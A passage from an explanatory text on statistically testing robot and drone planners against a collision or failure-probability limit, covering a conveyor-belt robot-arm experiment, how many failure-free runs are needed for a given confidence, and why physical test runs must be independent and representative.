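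Brudermüller and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to cross a conveyor belt without touching a box that reversed direction at random. Collisions were rare even when the limit on collision probability was very high. But the belt moved the box by the same random rule that the planner sampled from, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a wrong model. They made only 70 runs for each limit, and even 70 runs without a collision show only that the collision probability is below about 4.2%, with 95% confidence.

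### Testing on the real machine

Vincent and colleagues point out that the exact test also works with physical runs. It then no longer assumes an exact simulator, but it still needs the same number of runs. If a drone flight takes ten minutes, showing p ≤ 5% takes about ten hours of flying without a failure. Showing p ≤ 0.1% takes about 500 hours, and any failure may destroy a drone.

A short physical test can still catch a badly wrong simulator. If a policy passes in simulation but fails on 10% of real flights, it has only a 0.2% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. If it fails on 1% of real flights, which could still be ten times the permitted risk, that chance is 55%.

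The runs also have to be independent and match the conditions of actual use. Flights on the same afternoon share the weather, the battery and the state of the rotors, so they are not independent. If most failures happen in strong wind, 59 safe flights on a calm day do not establish a 5% limit for the whole year. The engineer has to spread the flights over the range of weather in which the drone will operate.
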